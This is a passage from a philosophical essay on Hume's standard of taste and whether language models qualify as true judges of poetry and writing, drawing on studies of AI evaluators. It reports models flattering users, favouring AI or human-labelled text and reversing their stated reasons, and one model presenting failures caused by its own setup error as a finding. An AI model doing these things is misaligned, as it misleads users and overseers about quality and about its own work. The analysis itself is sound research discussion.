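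Their argument draws on the philosopher Stanley Cavell. In one example, a man says that a pianist plays beautifully, and a friend objects that the performance had no structure. If the man answers only "Well, I liked it", Cavell thinks he has made a feeble retreat, though the same answer would be fine if they were discussing whether a wine is pleasant. The man should be ready to help his friend hear what he heard, in the hope that she will agree. Cavell also reinterprets Hume's story of the wine. He thinks critics are vindicated by getting other people to taste the iron, not by finding the key in the barrel. Learning from Clontle's book that Bowie rots does not make a reader hear anything wrong with Bowie.

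C. Thi Nguyen suggests that people try to judge art correctly for the sake of the conversations this leads to, much as someone might try to win at chess because she enjoys playing. Riggle has since proposed that these conversations needn't aim at agreement. He thinks they go well when people come to value each other's individuality, which he calls "vibing". Hansen and Adams compare this to a food court, where everyone orders separately and nobody can seriously challenge anyone else's choice. They would rather friends argued about which dishes to share. They add that even hostile arguments can be worthwhile, such as one in which the sculptor Donald Judd called an article by the critic Michael Fried "stupid".

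### Being right and taking someone's word for it

Clontle's ignorance makes it hard to tell what the spoof proves. Even if a book accurately gave the joint verdict of true judges on every album, someone who repeated its verdicts without listening to the music would miss the point of discussing it. But this wouldn't show that the verdicts were wrong, or that there was nothing to be right about. Similarly, a reader who copies the solutions from the back of a book of chess problems misses the point of the problems, but the solutions are still correct.

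Nguyen's account seems to need a standard of correctness, or at least a belief in one, since people can't try to get a judgement right if they think nothing would count as getting it right. The argument from the spoof therefore gives us a reason not to defer to a standard when we could look for ourselves, but no reason to doubt that the standard exists. Cavell goes further and denies that verdicts on art have a standard of correctness independent of our own experience and of the activity of judging. The absurdity of Clontle's book doesn't establish this, because we can explain the absurdity just as well by saying that people want to hear the music for themselves.

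Deferring to a better judge is sometimes sensible. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, discusses a scene from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows* in which a music teacher, Miss Beevor, takes her pupil Cordelia to play for a better-qualified judge named Fechter. Cordelia's playing angers Fechter, who tells Miss Beevor that people like her should be punished for encouraging students with no musical ear to attempt professional careers. Fileva thinks a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would conclude that Cordelia is no genius, and could do so on Fechter's word alone.

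That seems right, since Cordelia's future may depend on the answer and Miss Beevor has reason to doubt her own ear. She can correct her belief about Cordelia's talent by taking Fechter's word, but she would have to listen again to appreciate what is wrong with the playing.

### "Is it good?" and "Will I like it?"

Someone who asks whether a novel is good may want to know about its merit, as a prize juror does, or only whether she will enjoy it on a train journey. Oliver can believe that Mozart's music is greater than Radiohead's and still want to hear Radiohead tonight. If he asks what to put on, a friend who knows his habits will probably advise him better than Oscar would.

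Hansen and Adams describe a concierge, who listens to what another person likes and makes suggestions to match. They think this is a poor model for conversations about art. But matching suggestions to someone's taste is a good way to choose a book for the train, and it doesn't require true judges. Analytis and colleagues built a program that does the concierge's job for wine, predicting people's taste from the ratings of similar drinkers.

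Levinson links merit to enjoyment by arguing that better works will reward people who learn to appreciate them. Even if he is right, a work's merit is better evidence of what a reader could come to enjoy than of what she would enjoy now. The man with the greeting cards can therefore reasonably ask for more like them.

The poet can't use that kind of answer. She might ask whether her poem is good enough for a magazine, and an assistant that knows she likes tidy rhymes might reply that readers like her will love it. The reply may well be true, but she still won't know whether to send the poem.

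## What happens when true judges disagree?

Suppose the poet finds ten experienced readers with all five of Hume's qualities and asks them whether her poem is good enough for a magazine. Six say yes and four say no. If the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, it isn't clear that there is a standard for this poem. Hume expected such cases, and in the last nine paragraphs of his essay he discusses differences of taste for which nobody is to blame and the limits of his tolerance for them.

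### Ovid at twenty, Tacitus at fifty

Hume thinks that when two people's tastes differ, one of them usually has a defect such as prejudice or lack of practice. But in paragraph 28 he names two other causes, temperament (the "humours of particular men") and the manners and opinions of a person's age and country. When a difference comes from one of these, he says, "we seek in vain for a standard" that could reconcile the two sides.

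Hume's example of temperament could describe one man at different ages (paragraph 29). His favourite author may be Ovid, who wrote about love, at twenty, Horace at forty, and perhaps the historian Tacitus at fifty. He isn't correcting a mistake when his favourite changes, because Hume says we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, for a disposition like our own. People of the same age differ too (paragraph 30). Some like plain writing and others ornament. One reader minds every blemish, while another "pardons twenty absurdities and defects" for the sake of one elevated passage.

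A poem might have one wonderful line and nineteen slack ones. Two readers may both notice everything in it, so neither lacks delicacy, and still reach different verdicts because they give the wonderful line different weight.

The man of fifty who no longer prefers Ovid can still think him a great poet. Hume says it is an error for a critic to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn the rest, so a true judge who has little taste for satire should still recognise good satire. He also says that blameless differences in taste affect how much people praise a work but don't erase the boundary between beauty and ugliness. If so, true judges could disagree about whether a poem is good or very good, but not about whether doggerel is masterful.

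Hume doesn't argue for his limit, that true judges differ only in how much they like a work. Someone who loves ornament might find a plain poem lifeless, not just slightly less good. If a judge is supposed to judge by her feelings, it is hard to see how she could recognise good satire when she feels nothing reading it. Presumably Hume thinks she would feel some pleasure, only less than an enthusiast does.

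### Princesses who fetch water

Differences of culture have a similar effect. Hume says in paragraph 31 that modern readers need some effort to accept old stories in which princesses fetch water and kings cook their own dinners. Such scenes move modern readers less, though they aren't a fault in the poem. Comedy is especially hard to transfer between cultures. According to Hume, French and English audiences don't enjoy Terence's *Andria* or Machiavelli's *Clizia*, because the woman at the centre of the plot never comes on stage. He thinks an educated reader can make allowances for this but an ordinary audience can't.

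Hume refuses to make the same allowance for immorality. If a poet describes vicious behaviour without disapproval, Hume counts this as a real fault in the poem (paragraph 32). He thinks the inhumanity of some characters in Greek tragedy, and sometimes in Homer, considerably lowers the merit of the works. He can excuse the poet for sharing the manners of his age, but he still can't enjoy the poem. On this view, a critic is right to recoil from an epic's approval of cruelty, though she would be over-refined if the ruffs in an old portrait shocked her.

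Hume says in paragraph 33 that readers can easily imagine themselves into an outdated theory but not into an outdated morality. People often change their abstract opinions, but changing their feelings about cruelty would take "a very violent effort", and Hume thinks that someone confident of her moral standard is right not to make it. He treats religious belief as a harmless opinion until it becomes bigotry or superstition. He therefore thinks readers should overlook the absurdities of pagan religion, but that bigotry disfigures Racine's tragedy *Athalie*. Audiences in Paris applauded a scene in which the play's hero is horrified to find a woman merely talking to a priest of Baal.

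But confidence in a moral standard doesn't make it correct, and the Parisians who applauded *Athalie* were presumably confident too. Whether a difference between two critics is blameless can therefore depend on which of them is right about morality, and none of the five qualities of a true judge is a direct test of that. A modern reader could also apply Hume's rule to his own essay, since he writes contemptuously of the Qur'an early in it.

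### Are true judges people or ideals?

The philosopher Malcolm Budd complained in 1995 of Hume's "blithe optimism about the uniformity of response" among true judges. Budd saw no reason to expect two people who meet Hume's conditions to feel the same about a work. A critic can have a delicate ear, long practice, good sense and no prejudice, and still be melancholy by nature. Shelley replied in *Hume and the Joint Verdict of True Judges* (2013). He argues that true judges never disagree, by Hume's definition, and that Hume's appeal to the test of time shows they agree often enough to support the kind of standard he wanted.

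The first claim fits well with Shelley's view that a true judge in the full sense is never wrong. If any true judge could be wrong about a poem, all of them could be wrong together, and then their joint verdict couldn't be the standard. If they are never wrong, two of them can't contradict each other, at least where one side of a contradiction has to be mistaken. Perhaps judges don't give conflicting verdicts when they merely have different favourites, such as Ovid and Tacitus. So true judges might neither agree nor disagree on some poems, because they have no joint verdict to give.

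Hume partly supports this reading when he says that a practised critic can judge "without danger of mistake" (paragraph 18). But he is less demanding in paragraph 12, where an "entire or a considerable uniformity" of feeling among healthy people is enough to give us an idea of perfect beauty. He also remarks that people of delicate taste are easy to pick out in society, which would be an odd thing to say of critics who never make mistakes. Aesthetics Today's *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), a blog post about the exchange, largely agrees with Shelley but finds "never disagree" rather extreme.

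Other interpreters take true judges to be real people. Wieand thinks they make mistakes, and Galgut compares them to judges in common-law courts. When an appeal court splits three to two, the majority decides the case. But Hume asks for a joint verdict and never mentions counting votes, so the comparison doesn't show how to resolve a split of six readers to four.

Hume probably had an ideal in mind when he defined delicacy and real people in mind when he discussed where to find good critics. Either way, the poet can consult only real people, so she has to work out why her ten readers disagree. The four who said no may have missed something, and someone can point out the line they missed and see whether they change their minds. Or some of the ten may be as inconsistent as the wine judges who gave samples from the same bottle both a bronze and a gold, which she could check by asking them again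 in a month. If everyone sticks to their answer and the readers who said no are all over fifty, the difference is more likely to be blameless.

*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* argues that the judges' joint verdict includes their blameless differences, though most interpreters see such a split as a failure to reach a joint verdict. If so, the verdict on an ornate poem might be that it is splendid for readers who enjoy richness and tiring for readers who prefer brevity, which would tell the poet more than a yes or no.

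A defender of this interpretation has to explain why Hume says that people look in vain for a standard when their differences are blameless. One possible answer is that Hume means only a standard that would *reconcile* the two sides. The true judges' joint verdict could leave those differences unresolved and still rule out other opinions. For example, true judges of every temperament would presumably rank Milton above Ogilby.

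### Can two people contradict each other and both be right?

Suppose Ann says that one poem is better than another and Ben says it isn't. They seem to contradict each other. If the difference is blameless, neither has made a mistake. But when two people contradict each other, one of them normally says something false, which seems to be a mistake. Philosophers use the term "faultless disagreement" for a dispute in which the two sides contradict each other and neither has made a mistake, and they disagree about whether there are any.

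An easy solution is to say that Ann and Ben are each talking about their own taste. Then both can be right, but they no longer disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm cold" and the other says "I'm not".

On Kölbel's account, a person is correct to call a thing beautiful if and only if she would respond to it with a certain kind of pleasure under favourable conditions. This resembles the "if and only if" formula about true judges, except that the relevant judge is whoever is making the judgement. He compares the concept of beauty with concepts like *here* and *one's own uncle*, which different people correctly apply to different things. So Ann and Ben can both be right when she calls the poem beautiful and he doesn't.

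People can still make mistakes on Kölbel's account. Ann's verdict may be wrong if she was drunk, distracted or prejudiced when she read the poem, because she might respond differently in better conditions. The account also helps explain why anyone should care what is beautiful. If a poem would please Ann, she has a reason to read it. The fact that it would please an ideal judge gives her a reason only if she resembles that judge or has some further motive.

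The drawback is that someone who would favour Ogilby under good conditions is correct to say that Ogilby is better than Milton. Kölbel recognises this as a problem. He separates the correctness of a person's verdicts from the quality of her taste, so others can consistently accept that the verdict is correct for Ogilby's admirer and think that his taste is poor. Kölbel also separates both of these from skill at noticing the features of a work that cause people's responses. Ann can learn from an expert who has much more of this skill than she does, but she can't simply adopt the expert's verdicts unless she has reason to think their tastes are alike.

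Kölbel's account less clearly preserves the disagreement. If Ann says "my uncle is here" and Ben says "my uncle isn't here", they haven't contradicted each other. A defender of the account has to explain why "beautiful" is different.

The account also has an awkward consequence for a judge who cannot have the relevant feeling. Kölbel discusses a blind person who calls a painting beautiful. One answer is that she is never in favourable conditions, so it is trivially true that she would feel pleasure in them. But it is then just as trivially true that she would feel displeasure, so she could correctly call the painting both beautiful and ugly. Another answer he considers is that she only partly grasps visual beauty. An AI assistant that feels no pleasure in poems would raise the same problem, and neither answer would make its praise very useful to the poet.

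Realists can try to allow for faultless disagreement without making truth relative to anyone. In *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, Schafer (2011) argues that the faultless disagreement found in disputes about taste is compatible with a realist account of what people are saying. He tentatively concludes that realism about taste is, at least in some cases, far more plausible than most philosophers believe.

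A realist could say that "faultless" describes how people reached their verdicts, not whether the verdicts are true. Two doctors can each reason well from the evidence they have and reach opposite diagnoses. One of them is wrong, but neither is careless or incompetent. Similarly, Ann and Ben may both have read attentively and trusted responses that are usually reliable. This fits Hume's word "blameless" quite well, since people can be wrong without being to blame.

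Hume says there is no standard by which anyone could settle a preference between Ovid and Tacitus. This doesn't fit the kind of realism that holds there is a fact about which of them is better, even if nobody can discover it. In Cova's survey, many people took this realist view of what soup Caesar ate on his 21st birthday, but hardly anyone took it of the beauty of the *Mona Lisa*.

The remaining treatment is closer to Hume's view. A verdict is true if true judges agree on it, and neither true nor false if they disagree for blameless reasons. Philosophers sometimes treat vague words in a similar way. "He is bald" is true of a man with no hair and false of a man with a full head of hair, but it may be neither for someone in between.

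### A rule for ten judges

The third treatment needs a rule for deciding when judges have split. Suppose ten true judges must each choose between poem A and poem B. "A is better than B" is true if at least nine choose A, false if at most one does, and neither true nor false otherwise. The table's last column gives the chance of each exact result if each judge chose by tossing a fair coin.

| Votes for A | Votes for B | "A is better than B" | "B is better than A" | Chance with coin tosses |
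|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | True | False | 0.1% |
| 6 | 4 | Neither | Neither | 20.5% |
| 1 | 9 | False | True | 1.0% |

When true judges split six to four over which of two poems is better, the two sides contradict each other, but neither has said anything true or false. This is a weaker kind of faultless disagreement than Kölbel's, which allows both sides to be right. It is still true that good judges are divided between the poems, and that may be the most useful thing to tell the poet. How to score an AI evaluator that picks a side is a separate problem.

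Requiring nine votes makes it unlikely that the judges will seem to agree by luck. Suppose that true judges in general are evenly divided between the poems, and that ten of them vote independently. Each vote is then like a coin toss, and the ten votes can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. One of these gives A all ten votes, and ten give it exactly nine, because the single vote for B could come from any of the ten judges. So A gets nine or more votes in 11 cases out of 1,024, or about 1% of the time. If six votes were enough, the figure would be 38%.

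The chance of getting nine votes is about 1% only for a poem named in advance. B could also get nine votes by luck, so the chance that one poem or the other does is about 2%. An editor who compared a hundred pairs of equally admired poems this way should expect the judges to seem to agree on about two of the pairs.

The same strictness sometimes misses real agreement. If 90% of all true judges preferred A, a random panel of ten would give it nine or more votes only about 74% of the time. This matters if the ten are a sample of a larger group, but if they are the only true judges, their vote settles the question.

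The calculation also assumes that the judges decide independently. If nine of them always follow the tenth, every vote will be unanimous, and A could get all ten votes because the tenth judge was undecided and tossed a coin.

Even independent judges can agree for the wrong reason. Ten readers in their fifties might all choose Tacitus over Ovid. The rule would then make "Tacitus is better than Ovid" true, although for Hume this is a blameless preference. The panel must therefore include people of different ages, temperaments and cultures for its agreement to count as a standard. So even someone who thinks that only agreement makes a verdict true has reason to take seriously the idea that a joint verdict should encompass blameless differences.

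Allowing one dissenter can have an odd result when there are three poems. Suppose eight judges rank them A, B, C, the ninth ranks them B, C, A, and the tenth ranks them C, A, B. Nine judges prefer A to B, and nine prefer B to C, so both comparisons are true. But only eight prefer A to C, so "A is better than C" is neither true nor false. Requiring all ten votes would avoid this, but then one judge's lapse could keep any comparison from being true.

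How many good judges must call a poem masterful before the praise counts as true is partly arbitrary, since nothing important about a poem changes when its ninth supporter changes her mind. But if the user's poem is ordinary, with tidy rhymes and a familiar subject, ten good judges would probably all deny that it is masterful, and the assistant's praise would be false whatever number we chose. Blameless differences between judges can defend a flatterer's praise only when the poem is good enough for good judges to disagree about it.

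### What do professionals agree about?

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professional designers and other creative workers from 13 countries to judge work made by AI systems. The evaluators judged web pages, desktop applications, advertising images, brand images and product videos made in response to 93 prompts. For each prompt, they compared the outputs of four AI models two at a time, without knowing which model had made which, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They also rated every output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

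Hopkins and colleagues report 5,940 of these pairwise judgments, though the list of public files in their appendix gives only 3,174. The smaller number is closer to the 2,790 that their design would produce, with 93 prompts, six pairs per prompt and five evaluators.

The researchers expected evaluators to agree most about whether an output followed the prompt, less about usability, and least about visual appeal. Evaluators did consistently agree more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. They also agreed about obvious failures, such as unreadable text. Personal taste played a larger part once the outputs were competent. One evaluator compared an advertising image to luxury fashion photography, while another thought the same image looked cheap. This fits Hume's remark about works that are close in merit.

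Hopkins and colleagues also measured how much evaluators agreed at three stages of a project: exploring ideas, turning a chosen idea into a mockup, and refining the result. The measure, Kendall's W, is 1 when everyone ranks the options in the same order and 0 when their rankings cancel out completely.

| Type of work | Exploring ideas | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
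| Landing pages (the first page a visitor to a website sees) | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

Evaluators agreed more about advertising images as they turned to things they could check, such as lettering and contrast, but they agreed less about landing pages. By the refinement stage, every model was producing pages that worked, so evaluators increasingly cited personal preference to explain their choices.

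These figures show less agreement than they seem to. The study used about five evaluators for each type of work, and five people ranking the options at random would still score about 0.2 on average for each prompt. Hopkins and colleagues also measured how closely evaluators agreed about each model's work at each stage, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was below 0 in 12 of 60 cases and above 0.5 in only four. Part of the reason may be that one model's outputs are often similar in quality, which leaves evaluators few differences to agree about.

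Low agreement doesn't show that the differences are blameless. Hopkins and colleagues say in their summary that professional disagreement about creative work reflects "genuine differences in taste, not measurement error", but the ratings alone can't establish this because each evaluator compared each pair only once. Someone who chose on a whim looks the same as someone with a settled preference. Hodgson's wine judges tasted the same wine more than once, and showing evaluators the same pair again after a few weeks would help to separate whims from settled preferences.

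All five authors list Contra, the company that ran the study, as an affiliation, and one also lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Contra advertises on its *Human Creativity Benchmark* web page that it connects creative professionals with teams training AI models "to understand taste". It therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that no single score can replace many professionals' opinions. Other researchers can check that conclusion against the public dataset. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of evaluators limits the statistical strength of their results.

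None of the tasks involved judging a poem or an essay. Whether a work follows its prompt is closer to a matter of fact than of taste, since anyone can check whether an advertisement for a ring contains a ring. The agreement on that question doesn't show how often good readers would agree that a poem is masterful. The results for visual appeal are more relevant, and they suggest that the verdict on competent work may depend heavily on who evaluates it.

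## Do language models have the qualities Hume asked of a judge?

Finding ten experienced readers takes time, but a language model will give the poet an opinion in seconds. Some people argue that this opinion deserves respect because a language model comes closer than any human critic to Hume's description of a true judge.

A large model's training text contains more poetry and criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime, which seems to meet Hume's requirements of practice and comparison. The model has no friends or rivals among the poets, so it should be free from prejudice. It can pick out patterns of rhythm and wording that a tired reader would miss, which looks like delicacy. People who make this case usually concede that the model feels nothing, but they reply that it has learned from the record of what other people felt, since its training text shows which poems people quoted, taught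 and praised.

### Does vast reading amount to practice?

During training, a language model predicts the words of a poem one at a time, and the training procedure adjusts the model when it predicts badly. Practice in Hume's sense differs because it teaches a critic what pleases her in a work and how much. Predicting the next word requires information about how a line is likely to continue, whether or not the line is any good.

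The training text also includes what critics have written about famous poems, so a model can give an intelligent account of the merits of the *Iliad* by drawing on that criticism. A poem that nobody has discussed is therefore a better test of its judgement.

Comparison is easier to check, because a judge who compares works should give them different marks. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked human readers and one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as originality and surprise. Neither the readers nor the model knew who or what had written each story.

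Llama gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and value, and gave the human-written stories an average of 4.90 for creativity. The human readers gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 and the human-written ones 3.16, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Hume thought people overpraise trivial beauties because they have met nothing better. Llama's training text presumably included many better stories than these, yet it gave a hundred of them the highest possible mark. The instructions may partly explain this. They defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, so a story could earn a 5 for creativity without being excellent, whereas the readers' scale ran from poor to excellent.

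Developers can make a model compare works by showing it two and asking which is better. *UniCreative* (2026) trains a judge of creative writing this way, partly because such writing has no correct answers to score against. The model then can't give both works top marks. But a poet who asked whether her poem was masterful would learn only that it ranked above another poem.

### Is a model free from prejudice?

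A language model has no friendships with poets, but it may still favour one kind of author. Haverals and Martin tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026) using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells a trivial story about an argument on a bus in ninety-nine ways. They took thirty versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney, and had GPT-4 retell the story in the same thirty styles.

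In one study, 556 people and 13 language models read pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose which better matched the style. Some people saw no information about who wrote the passages, some saw correct labels, and others saw reversed labels that attributed GPT-4's passage to Queneau. The models judged under the same three conditions. The table shows how often people and models chose GPT-4's passage.

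| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the correct labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models were more biased than people were on average. Without labels, the models chose Queneau and GPT-4 almost equally often, so they had little reason to think that a human label indicated a better match.

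The models showed much the same bias when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when one label credited an award-winning AI and the other an unnamed human, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. GPT-4's writing doesn't explain it either. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages that all 14 had written, again paired with Queneau's, and the labels shifted their judgments by 25.8 points.

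The models often reversed their reasons when the labels were reversed. When GPT-4's Cockney passage was correctly labeled, the model Mistral Medium 3 dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang". When the passage was labeled as human-written, the same model found it "more natural and less forced". The second experiment produced 5,846 pairs of explanations in which a model discussed the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. In 32.5% of these pairs, the model preferred a different passage under the reversed labels. Arguments about whether a passage followed the rules of its style switched to favor the other passage about 30% of the time, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity.

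Hume wants the critic to consider nothing except the work. A reader who is unsure about a passage might still reasonably treat its author as evidence, but one of the exercises had an answer that anyone could check. It called for a lipogram, in this case a text without the letter "e". Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of trials when the label was correct and in 63.9% when the label credited a human. People chose it less often when the label credited a human than when it was correct, though only about thirty people judged it under each set of labels.

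Haverals and Martin asked which passage matched a style, not which was better. A passage can be perfect Cockney and still be tedious, so the labels might affect judgments of merit more or less than judgments of style. They ran the tests between April and June 2025, on models that are now old. Queneau's book was probably in the training data of some of these models, and they might have recognised his passages without any label. If they did, it is odd that false labels misled them so easily.

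When models don't know who wrote a text, they often favour AI writing instead, as Llama did with the short stories. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote sections of academic papers and then compared AI-written sections with ones by human experts. They preferred the AI versions in direct comparisons, and the AI version won every time they scored the sections against a list of criteria. After the researchers adjusted the criteria to fit examples of good human writing, the human versions scored higher. The verdict therefore depended heavily on the criteria, but the result isn't evidence that the humans wrote better, because the researchers assumed that from the start.

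More capable models won't necessarily be fairer. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and could even increase it. However, in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that models judging stories only slightly favoured those from their own model family.

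Garg also found that models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. Hume might not have called this prejudice, because he thought nobody was to blame for differences in temperament. But a poet who asks one model for its opinion ten times probably hears from a single temperament, which the model's developer chose, rather than the ten she would hear from if ten people read her poem.

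A model that favours AI writing without knowing who wrote it may prefer a familiar style, since it can't be favouring the author. But Hume thought it an error for a critic to approve of one kind of writing and condemn the rest. A model may mark down a poet's work only because it is unlike anything the model would write.

### Can models notice the finer touches?

In early 2025, leading models could hardly tell better writing from worse on a large test. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five collections of human judgements into the Writing Quality Benchmark. Each of its 4,729 items contains two responses to the same writing instruction and a record of which one people preferred. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored at best a few points above the 50% expected from guessing.

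The models did especially badly when comparing a person's text with an AI's. In one example, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and praised its own version for its emotional depth.

Chakrabarty and colleagues got much better results by training models on experts' edits. The experts had edited 1,282 paragraphs of AI writing to improve them, and the researchers used 1,000 of these to teach models to prefer the edited version to the original. The best of these models scored 74% on the benchmark. Nine experienced writers then judged new texts and agreed with the model's preference 66% of the time, or 72.2% when the model's scores differed by more than one point on its ten-point scale.

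Training on edits suits Hume's idea of delicacy. An editor who strikes out a dead phrase has noticed a small fault and shown exactly where it is, much as Sancho's kinsmen did when they tasted leather and iron in the wine. Such an improvement from a thousand edited paragraphs also suggests that the earlier failures were not a permanent limit of language models.

Scores also vary a good deal between tests. *UniCreative* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model from early 2025, agreed with people in 73.1% of comparisons on a test of creative writing, while the paper's own specially trained judge agreed in 80.7%. The Writing Quality Benchmark alone therefore does not show that every general-purpose model of that period was judging at random.

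The 2026 study of short stories is less encouraging. Tutone and colleagues compared Llama's rankings of the human-written stories with readers' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was only 0.01 for surprise, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. It was 0.23 for creativity and highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, meaning richness of detail.

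Llama's marks for creativity followed its marks for elaboration more closely than anything else and had no clear connection with its marks for surprise, whereas the readers connected creativity with novelty, originality and surprise. Detail is one of the easiest things to see in a story, so Llama fits rather well Hume's description of critics who lack delicacy and respond only to the most obvious qualities.

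However, the readers were 115 volunteers, ranging from professors to people with no academic background, and not true judges. Each story also received only about two ratings, which makes the correlations look worse than they should. Suppose two readers' ratings of the same stories typically correlate at 0.2. The average of two ratings would then correlate at only about 0.58 with the opinion of a very large group of such readers (√(2 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2)), or roughly 0.39 on Kendall's scale. Even a judge that knew exactly what readers in general thought would score only about 0.39, so Llama's 0.31 for elaboration would be quite good.

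Its 0.01 for surprise would still be very poor, perhaps partly because Llama gave the human-written stories an average of 4.77 out of 5 for surprise, which left few differences among its scores to compare with the readers' ratings. Llama 3.3 is also older than the models that wrote the AI stories, and Tutone and colleagues tested no other judge, so a leading model of late 2026 may do better.

### Good sense

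Strong sense lets a critic see how a work's parts fit together. Of the qualities Hume asked for, it is the one that one would most expect a language model to have, since the leading models reason well about many other things.

The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), which covers an earlier round, found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its style and asked it to design a graphic, but the model crammed in too much information for the graphic to communicate effectively. A human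 designer produced a simple, clear chart. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

Both cases involve making things rather than judging them, and a person can be a good critic of charts without being able to draw one. But GPT-6 Astra also misjudged its own results. The lipogram is a clearer failure of judgement. GPT-4o Mini, one of the models that chose GPT-4's version, praised it for leaving out the letter "e" throughout. Language models of that period were known to be bad at tasks involving individual letters. The model may therefore have reasoned well enough about a text it couldn't see properly, but a critic still needs to be able to tell whether a poem keeps to its form.

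### Can a judge feel nothing?

Hume's critic judges by feeling pleasure or displeasure, and the five qualities make her feelings a better guide to the work. If a language model feels nothing, it has no feelings that practice and comparison could improve.

Nobody knows whether language models feel anything. The nearest thing to surprise that researchers can easily measure in a model is its perplexity, which is high when the model is bad at predicting the words of a text. Tutone and colleagues compared Llama's perplexity for each story with the marks it gave, and found that it tended to give slightly lower marks for surprise to stories whose words it predicted less accurately. Perplexity is a crude measure, since a spelling mistake can raise it and a plot twist in plain words may not, but Llama's marks for surprise evidently did not reflect even this limited kind of surprise.

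If feeling matters, we might expect models to do worst on the qualities that readers judge mainly by feeling. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found this pattern in short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Five people and seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 200 texts. On the human-written texts, the models' ratings correlated with the human average at about 0.40 for originality, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness.

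Disagreement among the five people could also explain the result, rather than a lack of feeling. If they disagreed with one another most about attractiveness, their average would be hard for anyone to match. Modarres and colleagues also found that simple statistics about the words in a text matched people's ratings of originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best model did, or better. Computing these statistics takes no feeling or understanding, so a program can match human ratings to some extent without judging the text at all.

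A critic who loses all pleasure in poetry after an illness can still tell a poet fairly reliably what her colleagues will think, because she remembers how good poems used to affect her and knows her colleagues' tastes. A magazine would be sensible to keep employing her. But she is now predicting other people's responses, so if her colleagues love a poem she expected them to hate, the mistake is hers. A language model that feels nothing is in the same position, except that it has no past pleasure to remember.

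If merit depends on the responses of suitable observers, a true judge differs from a predictor of true judges in that only the judge's response is part of the joint verdict. Suppose ten true judges approve of a poem. If an eleventh does not, their verdict becomes less united. But if a thousand predictors had forecast that the ten wouldn't approve, all thousand forecasts would be wrong and the verdict would be unchanged.

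The difference matters less if McGorrigan is right that true judges only detect merit. A tape measure needs no feelings to measure a table, and a model might learn to detect the same merits as a good critic by other means. But McGorrigan also thinks that merit depends on what people tend to find beautiful, so people would still have to check the model against human responses before trusting it.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports that AI systems had produced. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. A predictor can get the higher figure by picking the report that most experts prefer, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was a better judge of research than the experts were. Suppose 70% of experts favour one report in every pair. Two experts chosen at random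 will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), while a predictor that always picks the more popular report will agree with an expert 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 came close to 70%, but the test used only ten pairs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

A predictor this good would be very useful to the poet, at least if it worked as well for poems as for research reports. She wants to know what experienced readers will think, and she may not care whether the assistant enjoyed her poem. The risk of a wrong prediction is greatest if her poem is unusual, because the predictor relies on what people have thought of other works. True judges can read the new poem and find out whether they like it. Human critics also misjudge new kinds of work, but they can change their minds when they reread it.

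### Whose verdicts does a model learn to predict?

A model might also become good at predicting the judgements of people who are not true judges. Karim (2026) suggests in *Artificial Aesthetics* that training on human ratings combines the judgements of many true judges, so that AI companies have in effect industrialised Hume's standard. If so, an assistant trained this way would have learned what the poet wants to know.

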